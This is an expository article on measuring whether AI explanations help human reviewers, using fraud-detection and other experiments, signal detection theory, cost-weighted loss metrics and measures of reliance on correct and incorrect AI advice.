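Asking reviewers whether an explanation helped is much cheaper than measuring their errors. In the fraud study, the answers would have been misleading. After each decision, analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and also rated the information they had been given:

| Arm | Sure of the decision (5 of 5) | High-quality information (4 or 5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
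| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data plus score | 24% | 54% |
| Plus SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| Plus LIME | 36% | 68% |

Analysts were three times as likely to be sure of their decisions with LIME as with the data alone. LIME also had the highest PDR, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues expected more confident analysts to escalate fewer transactions. When analysts saw the model's score, their confidence rose and the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. When they also saw explanations, confidence rose again in the LIME and TreeInterpreter arms, but the escalation rate didn't fall further.

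Practice could explain some of the rise in confidence, since the explanations came last. It can't explain all of it, because the placebo arms came after the genuine ones and confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. Analysts also rated the information in the placebo arms lower than in the data-only arm, even though the placebo arms included the same data plus the score, so they evidently noticed that the features were poor. The ratings therefore measure something about an explanation, such as whether it seems reasonable, but they can't replace a measure of decisions.

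A larger experiment with laypeople found a similar mismatch for satisfaction. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants solved ten practice problems and saw the right answers. One group got no explanations, another got placebos that restated the answer, and a third got useful explanations, such as that people with long lives should claim later to increase their monthly payments. All three groups then solved ten more problems without help.

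People who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Their average ratings were statistically equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier experiment on chess puzzles by the same team, also found higher scores with useful explanations than with placebos, but no significant difference in satisfaction.

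The result shows that a placebo comparison can detect an explanation that works, which is useful for fraud review. But these participants were novices learning a rule, while the fraud analysts already knew their job.

Researchers have also begun to replace human participants with language models, which makes such experiments even cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The researchers report that adding text raised the models' stated confidence whatever the text contained, but in the first task the explanation itself raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which wasn't significant. These results are weak evidence about people, whose confidence may respond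 to text differently.

### Where the costs came from

PDR depends on four numbers that the fraud data could only partly supply. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose them after the experiment, from transaction records and conversations with the analysts.

The estimate of a customer's future value has the best support. Customers returned an average of 2.3 times in a year, and the researchers raised this to 3 to allow for later years. The records didn't include how often blocked customers abandon a purchase, so the researchers assumed half. They set the probability of permanently losing a customer at 10% because the merchant was confident of keeping its customers. They chose a miss cost of 3 after the analysts said that missing a fraud was worse than blocking an honest customer, but this doesn't establish how much worse.

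Setting the parameters after seeing the decisions is risky, because a researcher could choose ones that favour a preferred conclusion. The team therefore recalculated PDR with the miss cost ranging from 1 to 6, future value from 0 to 5, and a range for each of the two probabilities. None of the 320 combinations produced a statistically significant difference in PDR between arms, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the particular parameters they picked.

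In other studies, the way errors are weighted can change which comparisons are significant. Shymanski and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each answer, which fell by a quarter for every year of error and reached zero at four years. The group with useful explanations earned significantly more than the group without explanations (p = 0.036), but its errors in years weren't significantly smaller (p = 0.073). The bonus treats errors of four and eight years as equally bad. An actual retiree would lose pension income, which the bonus doesn't measure.

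PDR also assumes that costs rise in proportion to the order's value. This is reasonable for the lost goods, but less so for the longer-term costs. A customer who places a $20 order might have spent thousands later, and a card processor's penalty may depend on the number of frauds that get through as well as their value.

It may also be too generous to assume that senior analysts are always right. The cost model in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which compares algorithms rather than groups of people, allows for mistakes by the expert who receives a referred case:

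expected cost of a referral = cost of the review + expert's error rate × cost of the error

In the fraud study, this would matter most for the data-only arm, where analysts escalated 5.9% of orders. If senior analysts got a tenth of escalated orders wrong, and 15% of those orders were fraudulent, the data-only arm's PDR would rise by about 0.2 points and the score arm's by less than 0.1. The assumption seems harmless here, but it wouldn't be if reviewers escalated a third of their cases.

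Even a perfect estimate of today's costs might go out of date. In the interviews, the analysts said that managers often give them new goals. An analyst might specialise in high-value orders or in one region, and the manager may want quicker reviews during the Black Friday rush. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that a single metric can't capture all of this.

### Changing the cost of a miss

Since the right costs are uncertain and can change, it is useful to know which conclusions hold under different costs. Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't settle on one set of costs define a class of decision problems and look at the worst case across it. Medical researchers often plot results over a range of costs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares two such graphs, decision curves and cost curves. A decision curve usually includes lines for treating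 every patient and treating none, so readers can see whether using the model is better than having no model.

The same approach works for the fraud study. The next table gives PDR for three miss costs, assuming all orders have equal value and everything else is unchanged. The last two rows show what the merchant would lose with no analysts.

| Arm | Miss costs 1 × order | Miss costs 3 × order | Miss costs 6 × order |
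|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 6.0% | 10.5% | 17.3% |
| Data plus score | 4.6% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| Plus SHAP | 4.8% | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 5.0% | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| Plus LIME | 4.3% | 9.7% | 17.8% |
| Plus random features | 4.7% | 10.1% | 18.2% |
| Plus irrelevant features | 5.0% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Approve everything | 4.4% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
| Decline everything | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

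Analysts with the score made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than analysts with only the data, so the score arm performed better whatever cost is assigned to each kind of error.

The ranking of the explanation arms depends on how much a missed fraud costs relative to the order. LIME ranks first when a miss costs no more than the order, because analysts with LIME blocked the fewest honest customers. When a miss costs more than about 1.7 times the order, the score alone is better than LIME. Above 4.9 times, LIME is also worse than the data alone, because the additional missed frauds cost more than is saved by blocking fewer honest customers.

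At a miss cost of 1, most arms do slightly worse than the baseline of approving everything, so the merchant would have little reason to employ analysts for these orders. At a miss cost of 6, analysts who saw irrelevant features do slightly worse than the baseline of declining everything.

Costs also affect which advice is worth giving. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) includes a medical case in which a missed disease costs three times as much as a false positive. One AI advisor took these costs into account, and its advice was almost always to change a negative diagnosis to a positive one. If reviewers accepted such advice, their FPR might rise and their accuracy fall even as total costs went down.

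### Noise from order values

These rankings treat all orders as equal in value, and most of the differences are small. Real order values add more random variation, because one large order can change an arm's result.

Amarasinghe and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty of PDR in their tests. They estimated it with a formula for the variance of a ratio, then checked the estimate by drawing 1,000 random samples of 500 transactions and recalculating PDR each time. But they calculated statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference, only for decision time. They left out PDR because they had found no significant differences in it, which is a reason to calculate power, since a study with low power is likely to miss real differences.

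A rough calculation suggests that the study had low statistical power. If all orders had the same value, chance alone would give the difference in PDR between two arms a standard error of about 1.2 points. The observed gap of 2.7 points between LIME and the score alone would then be significant at the study's 0.10 threshold. But if the standard deviation of order values equaled their average, the standard error would rise to about 2 points, and a gap would have to reach about 3.3 points to be significant. The merchant lost 8.9% of attainable revenue with the score alone, so an explanation would have to change that loss by more than a third for its effect to be reliably distinguishable from chance.

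The lack of significant differences in PDR is therefore only weak evidence that the explanations had no effect on revenue. Still, the study found no benefit, and all three explanation arms had a higher PDR than the score alone.

Researchers can reduce this noise by sorting past transactions by value before assigning them, so that each arm gets a similar share of large orders. They can also publish the total value of missed frauds and of blocked legitimate orders in each arm. A merchant with different costs could then use those two totals and the value of all legitimate orders to calculate its own PDR.

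## The case for separating discrimination from decision threshold

An explanation can change the amount of fraud that reviewers catch without making them better at recognising it. If it makes them more suspicious, they flag more orders, so they catch more frauds and block more honest customers. If it reassures them, they do less of both. Psychologists who study detection therefore split performance into discrimination, which is how well a reviewer tells positive cases from negative ones, and the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling a case positive.

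The distinction matters because a manager can easily move the threshold with an instruction or a bonus scheme. Better discrimination requires new information or better use of what is already on the screen, and an explanation should help reviewers with one or the other.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is positive. An honest customer who sends a gift to a new address can look suspicious, and a careful fraudster can look ordinary, so the evidence varies within each class and the two distributions overlap. In the standard version, both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, and positive cases have a higher average. The reviewer says "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

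The evidence is in standard deviations, with zero midway between the averages for negative and positive cases. The distance between the averages is d' ("d-prime"), so negative cases average −d'/2 and positive cases average +d'/2. The threshold is at c. The TPR is the share of positive cases above c, and the FPR is the share of negative cases above c.

To get from the observed rates back to d' and c, researchers use the function z, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) = 1, and by symmetry z(16%) = −1. In this notation:

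z(TPR) = d'/2 − c

z(FPR) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c:

d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

A reviewer with a d' of 0 can't tell the classes apart at all. A positive c means the reviewer is strict and wants a lot of evidence, and a negative c means the reviewer is lenient. Some researchers report a different measure of the threshold, β, which equals e raised to the power c × d'.

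A reviewer with a discrimination score (d') of 1 and a decision threshold (c) of 0 catches 69% of positive cases and wrongly flags 31% of negative ones. If c rises to 0.5, those rates fall to 50% and 16%. When 15% of cases are positive, this change raises accuracy from 69% to 79%, although the reviewer has become no better at telling cases apart. When most cases are positive, a more lenient threshold can also raise accuracy without improving discrimination, as *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) points out for an AI model that judges damage to buildings.

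*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts became more accurate at recognising AI-generated images after a training session. Most of the gain was in discrimination, because d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the decision threshold, c, changed by only −0.12, which wasn't significant. Separating the two mattered here because the session had shown analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to say "AI" more often.

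### The two fraud studies recalculated

Neither fraud team reported d' or c, so the values below are calculated from the published TPRs and FPRs, which pool all three analysts' decisions.

| Arm | d', 2021 study | c, 2021 study | d', 2022 study | c, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Data plus score | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Plus SHAP | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
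| Plus TreeInterpreter | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Plus LIME | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Plus random features | – | – | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Plus irrelevant features | – | – | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, analysts with LIME caught fewer frauds than analysts with the data alone, but they also blocked fewer honest customers. Discrimination (d') was almost the same in the two arms, at 0.64 and 0.67, but the decision threshold (c) was stricter with LIME. A rough test that treats every decision as independent puts the difference in c at about two standard errors. The standard error of the difference in d' is about 0.27, so the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of 0.4.

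LIME raised d' from 0.18 with the score alone to 0.67, and this comparison is the fairer test of the explanation. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors before any correction for multiple comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. It didn't recur in the second study, where d' was lower in all five explanation arms than with the score alone.

The threshold results, however, were consistent across the studies. In all eight explanation arms, analysts set a stricter threshold for flagging orders than they did with the score alone. This held even when the explanation listed irrelevant features, so the content of the genuine explanations probably wasn't the cause. The explanation arms came last, so the analysts may just have become less willing to flag orders over time.

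The d' values in the second study are probably a little too high, especially for the data-only arm, because Amarasinghe and colleagues counted escalated orders as correct.

### An experiment that measured the threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, designed an experiment around d' and c. They recruited 320 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed results from 290. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, although some of the words were misleading. The AI's advice came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had selected to be right 70% of the time. Each participant did 10 training puzzles with feedback and 10 test puzzles without it, in one of five arms:

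- no AI
- a yes-or-no recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and cues about the AI's uncertainty
- a recommendation with tools for exploring alternative interpretations
- the exploration tools without a recommendation, which Benk and Miller call "hypothesis-driven" support

Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the arms. Benk and Miller measured accuracy with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. But the threshold, c, was lower than for people who had no AI, by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and exploration tools. Exploration tools without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which wasn't significant (p = 0.137).

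An explanation study needs a middle arm in which people see only the model's recommendation. Adding the explanation and uncertainty cues lowered the decision threshold by a further 0.15, about two and a half standard errors on a rough calculation from the published figures. A study that recorded only accuracy would have found no effect. It would also have missed that people in the recommendation-only and explanation arms became more lenient between training and testing, while people in the control and hypothesis-driven arms didn't.

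Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and recommend designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But the control group's standard was very strict. At the baseline c of 1.16, someone with a d' of 1 would notice only a quarter of the themes present. If half of the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best c would be 0, and the shift would have been in the right direction.

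Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, because task knowledge predicted d' but not c. But their participants were laypeople, and the lack of a significant relationship among them is weak evidence about professional analysts. In the fraud studies, analysts became slightly stricter when they saw the model's score, the opposite of the effect in the word puzzles.

### Where the threshold should be

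Whether a shift is harmful depends on where the threshold ought to be, and signal detection theory gives an answer. Suppose a reviewer sees evidence x, and let f₊(x) and f₋(x) be the heights of the positive and negative curves at that point. With prevalence p, the reviewer should say "positive" when the expected cost of letting the case through exceeds the expected cost of flagging it:

p × f₊(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f₋(x) × cost of a false alarm

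Rearranging puts the curves on one side:

f₊(x) / f₋(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves with the same spread, the ratio on the left equals e raised to the power d' × x. It is 1 at the midpoint, where the curves cross, and it grows to the right. Taking logarithms and dividing by d' gives the best threshold:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

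The best threshold is higher when positives are rare, because most alarms would otherwise be false, and lower when misses are more harmful. In a pharmacy, for example, a false alarm about a pill causes a minor disruption while a miss could lead to a dispensing error, so *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* favours systems that flag readily.

In the second fraud study, a blocked honest order costs 0.8 times its value and a missed fraud costs 3 times. Both costs are proportional to the order's value, so the best threshold is the same for cheap and expensive orders. Analysts reached a d' of 1.16 with the score. At that d', the best threshold, c, is about 0.36 when 15% of orders are fraudulent and −1.14 when half are.

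At a threshold of −1.14, which serves the merchant best, an analyst would catch 96% of frauds and block 71% of honest customers. Losses would be smaller than at a neutral threshold, but accuracy on the balanced sample would be 62% instead of 72%.

With the score alone, the analysts' threshold was 0.60 at the natural mix, which was somewhat too strict but hardly affected the loss. If every order had the same value, moving to the best threshold, 0.36, would cut the loss per 100 orders from 31.0 units to 30.4. With LIME, the loss was 33.0 units, and it would have been 31.1 at the best threshold for that arm's d'. About two-thirds of LIME's disadvantage against the score alone therefore came from analysts being stricter, which a manager could correct by asking them to flag more orders. If LIME's true TPR was 34%, as the suspected misprint implies, that share falls to about 30%.

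In the first study's data-only arm, where d' was 0.64, the formula gives a best threshold of also 0.64 for the analysts' normal 15% fraud rate, close to their actual threshold of 0.68. The analysts may have applied the threshold they use at work to a sample with far more fraud, although the cost estimates are too rough for the match to prove this.

### Treating the model's mistakes as the signal

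*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to a reviewer who is looking for the AI's errors rather than for fraud. Laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight to reduce the risks of using AI, but Langer and colleagues argue that people can't reliably do this unless they can detect wrong or unfair outputs. In this setting, a positive case is an incorrect output, d' measures how well the overseer recognises errors, and c measures how much evidence the overseer wants before reporting one.

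The application to inaccurate outputs is straightforward, but for unfair outputs someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can say which outputs are errors and neither rate has a meaning. Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both quantities, and some evidence supports this. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that the information people received before and during the task changed how well they detected errors in AI-extracted text.

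This approach shows why overseeing a fairly good system is hard. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer has a d' of 1, and missing an error is as harmful as rejecting a correct output. The best threshold is then ln(9), or about 2.2. At that threshold it is rational for the overseer to accept nearly everything, which means catching fewer than 5% of the AI's errors. If missing an error is nine times as harmful as rejecting a correct output, the best threshold drops to 0, and the overseer catches 69% of the errors but also rejects 31% of the correct outputs. Improving both rates requires better discrimination, because moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other.

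A study needs both correct and incorrect outputs to separate discrimination from decision threshold. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only six reported noticing the decline without being asked directly about changes in the system. Every output in the last block was wrong, so the 58% is also the rate at which participants rejected errors. Because the block had no correct outputs that they could reject by mistake, it can't show whether they failed to recognise the errors or recognised them and were reluctant to overrule the AI.

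Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a related version of signal detection analysis for cases where people initially disagree with the advice. A hit means following correct advice, and a false alarm means following wrong advice. Across ten datasets, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a d' of only about 0.43. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d' across 16 conditions that included them.

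Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs enough knowledge of the situation, the power to change the outcome, self-control and the right intentions. A high d' is evidence only of the knowledge, since an analyst can recognise every error without being able to override the model.

### When the curves have different spreads

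The formulas for d' and c assume that evidence varies equally in both classes. The evidence may well vary more in fraud cases, since some thieves are clumsy and others imitate the cardholder's habits. If so, a change in threshold can look like a change in discrimination.

Suppose negative cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and positive cases average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A reviewer with a threshold at 1 has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%, so the formula gives a d' of 1.00. If the same reviewer moves the threshold to 2, the formula gives 1.33, even though the reviewer is no better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

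This could affect the comparison with LIME. If fraud cases had 1.5 times the spread, the distance between the averages would be 0.46 with the data alone and 0.36 with LIME, so LIME would look slightly worse instead of slightly better. Under either assumption, the difference between LIME and the data alone is well within the noise.

Some researchers use measures that don't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes A' for discrimination and B''D for the threshold to evaluate explanations in recommender systems. On the 2021 fraud rates, A' is 0.70 both with the data alone and with LIME, which agrees with d'. But one TPR and one FPR can't determine the shapes of two curves, so the agreement doesn't show that the spreads are equal.

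### Pooled reviewers and short tests

Pooling reviewers usually makes discrimination look worse when their thresholds differ. If two analysts both have a d' of 1, but one has a threshold of 0 and the other 1.5, their average TPR is 42.5% and their average FPR is 16.6%, which give a d' of 0.78.

An explanation that made the analysts' thresholds more alike would therefore raise the pooled d' even if nobody's discrimination improved. This may have happened in the 2021 study. Analysts agreed with each other least when they saw only the score, the condition with the lowest pooled d', and most when they saw LIME. Differences in threshold could explain some of the gap between 0.18 and 0.67, but probably not all of it.

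Calculating d' and c for each reviewer is the obvious solution, but it leaves few cases for each calculation. Benk and Miller gave each person ten test puzzles. If five of them contained the theme, each person's TPR could only be a multiple of 20%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of positive cases, and does the same for false alarms and negative cases. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. For someone who judges five puzzles of each kind perfectly, the first method gives a d' of 2.77 and the second gives 2.56.

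The corrections can also make a reviewer who made no errors appear strict. Suppose a reviewer correctly decides all 3 frauds and all 17 legitimate orders in a sample. The first method adjusts the TPR to 87.5% and the FPR to 2.8%, which makes c about 0.38. A positive c indicates strictness, but here it is positive only because the sample contained few frauds.

Short tests also limit the range of c. With five puzzles of each kind and the first correction, a person who never reported a theme would have a c of 1.38, the highest value possible. If Benk and Miller's test resembled this, their baseline of 1.16 was close to the maximum.

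Multilevel models are a compromise between pooling and separate calculations. They estimate each reviewer's d' and c together with the group averages, and pull the estimates for reviewers with little data towards those averages. Three analysts are too few for this, because the model must also estimate how much reviewers differ.

### Using confidence ratings

Researchers can get more from each case by asking how sure the reviewer is. Suppose reviewers judge 100 frauds and 100 legitimate orders on a four-point scale:

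| Answer | Frauds | Legitimate orders | TPR if this answer and those above count as "fraud" | FPR on the same basis | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely fraud | 20 | 5 | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Probably fraud | 20 | 10 | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
| Probably legitimate | 30 | 25 | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Surely legitimate | 30 | 60 | 100% | 100% | – |

Each row except the last acts as a different threshold, so one set of answers gives three pairs of rates instead of one. Plotting these pairs, with TPR against FPR, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a reviewer along the curve, while better discrimination raises the whole curve.

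The ratings also let us test the equal-spread assumption. If it holds, a plot of z(TPR) against z(FPR) should be a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope here is 0.98, so d' is nearly the same at every threshold. If positive cases had 1.5 times the spread of negative ones, the slope would be about 0.67.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises discrimination without assuming bell curves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and here it is 0.68. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change if an explanation makes everyone's ratings more extreme without reordering the cases. But it loses information if reviewers become so confident that they give most cases the same rating.

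Some researchers use AUC to evaluate the AI's confidence rather than the human reviewer's discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses it to measure how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Amarasinghe and colleagues collected five-point confidence scores, which would suit this method. Combining each score with the choice to approve or decline gives a ten-point scale from "surely legitimate" to "surely fraud". With the true labels, these ratings would be enough to draw an ROC curve for each arm and each analyst without reviewing more orders.

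## The case for scoring reliance on right and wrong advice

An explanation that makes reviewers trust a model more will help them when the model is right and harm them when it is wrong. If a study averages over both kinds of case, these effects can cancel out. Many researchers therefore split their results by whether the model's advice was correct. They call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

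This method only works if the advice can be right or wrong. The analysts in the fraud studies saw a score, which is neither right nor wrong, so the fraud examples below assume that the model instead recommends approving or declining each order.

Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations improve reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, list five that covered right and wrong advice. All five tested attribution methods, as the fraud studies did. The explanations improved reliance in two experiments, worsened it in two and had no effect in one.

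### Answers before and after advice

The simplest method is to count how often reviewers follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that a reviewer who agrees with right advice might have given the same answer without it. They therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because in the others nobody can tell whose judgement the reviewer followed. This gives two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

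RAIR = initial errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors followed by right advice

RSR = correct initial answers kept after wrong advice / all correct initial answers followed by wrong advice

A reviewer who always knew whether to believe the model would score 100% on both.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 orders and initially get 70 of them right. The model gets 90 right. One group then sees only the model's recommendations, and another also sees explanations. Nobody changes an answer that matches the model's.

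| First answer | Model's advice | Orders | Finally right, recommendation only | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 12 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both groups reach 80% accuracy, but the explanation raises RAIR from 44% (12 of 27) to 56% (15 of 27) and lowers RSR from 71% (5 of 7) to 29% (2 of 7).

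*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same measures to advice from a language model and also divides RAIR by the rate of over-reliance (1 − RSR). In the example, this ratio falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. A value below 1 means reviewers give up right answers at a higher rate than they correct wrong ones. The ratio can be misleading by itself, since someone who accepts 2% of right corrections and 1% of wrong ones scores 2 while ignoring nearly all the advice.

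Studies also use different terms for the same behavior. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, correcting an initial error after right advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Researchers can avoid the confusion by publishing the counts, as in the table above.

### When the model is usually right

The example hides the harm because the model is rarely wrong. If q is the share of cases where the model is right, then:

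accuracy = q × accuracy after right advice + (1 − q) × accuracy after wrong advice

With the explanation, accuracy after right advice rises from 83.3% to 86.7%, while accuracy after wrong advice falls from 50% to 20%. Right advice is nine times as common, so the 3.3-point gain offsets the 30-point loss in overall accuracy. The skew toward right advice is separate from the skew in fraud rates and would be just as strong if half of the orders were fraudulent.

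It also leaves little data on over-reliance. Only seven of the 100 orders count towards RSR, and a fall from five to two could easily be chance (p is about 0.29). At these rates, getting 100 such orders would take more than 1,400 in total. The number is also hard to plan for, because a researcher can choose how many wrong recommendations to include but not how often reviewers will start out right on them. Jesus and colleagues avoided precision for a similar reason.

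One solution is to include more wrong recommendations than the model would normally make. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 66.7% without the explanation and 53.3% with it. This makes the harm obvious, but the drop exaggerates the effect the explanation would have at work. It is better to report accuracy after right and wrong advice separately, then combine the two using the model's real accuracy. This still assumes that people treat advice the same way in the study as at work, and they may well become more sceptical when half of it is wrong.

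The skew is probably milder in fraud review than in this example, because analysts see the orders about which the model is least certain.

### Explanations that make people follow wrong advice

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this trade-off. RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features (99% confidence interval for the difference: 0.3% to 32.9%). But RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation (95% interval: 1.0% to 24.6%). Both intervals only just exclude zero, so the effects could be large or negligible.

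Explanations written by language models may have a similar problem. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only this prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or, at the most extreme, written in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

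Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but the share of predictions people followed did (p = 0.03). People followed a significantly larger share when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone. The extreme explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues then split the decisions by whether GPT-4o was right. Reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, and much of the overall increase came from the wrong ones. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance, but it fits the flat accuracy. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, they would have gained 3.5 points of accuracy from the right ones and lost 1.5 from the wrong ones. The net gain of two points would have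 been too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

An overall reliance score can rise without people getting better at recognising bad advice, because when most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in plain language raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within the noise. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

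### Some wrong advice is harder to catch

The effect of wrong advice also depends on how plausible the advice is and how the interface presents it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied people reporting illegal posts on a mock social network. EU law requires platforms to let people report such posts. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post broke.

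The experiment split 450 participants equally into three groups. The first had no AI. The second saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, which is the usual form of explained advice. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected, in a format called "evaluative AI". Each person in the two AI groups handled one illegal post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong in the evaluative format, its strongest arguments supported the wrong provision.

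| | Suggestion with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Half of the AI's outputs in this study were wrong, which favors showing arguments for and against. With right and wrong outputs weighted equally, accuracy is 78% for that format and 66% for the single suggestion. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the single suggestion would be slightly ahead, at 82.6% against 81.2%. The two formats would be equal if the AI were right about 86% of the time. That figure is rough because the 4.7-point difference after right advice wasn't statistically significant.

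Sekwenz and colleagues also compared three types of AI error. A near miss was a closely related provision, such as incitement instead of hate speech. An overbroad error was a related provision that covered too much, and an out-of-scope error was legally irrelevant. Near misses reduced accuracy most, which makes sense because they are the most plausible.

The evaluative format helped most with near misses, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 11. The estimates imply that this advantage disappeared for out-of-scope errors, where the odds ratio is 10.96 × 0.07, or about 0.8, although Sekwenz and colleagues write that the format had an advantage for all three types of error. People may not need help to reject advice that is obviously irrelevant. A study that used only errors this obvious would therefore underestimate over-reliance.

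The experiment doesn't show that the rationale caused the over-reliance, because no group saw a suggested provision without a rationale. The evaluative format also included no recommendation, so people had less to over-rely on.

### One-sided advice

The type of advice can matter even when the model's accuracy stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a model's advice. One of the two models was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. Each person judged 60 cases with each model. The researchers chose cases so that both models were right exactly half the time, which gave them as much wrong advice as right advice to study.

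| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |

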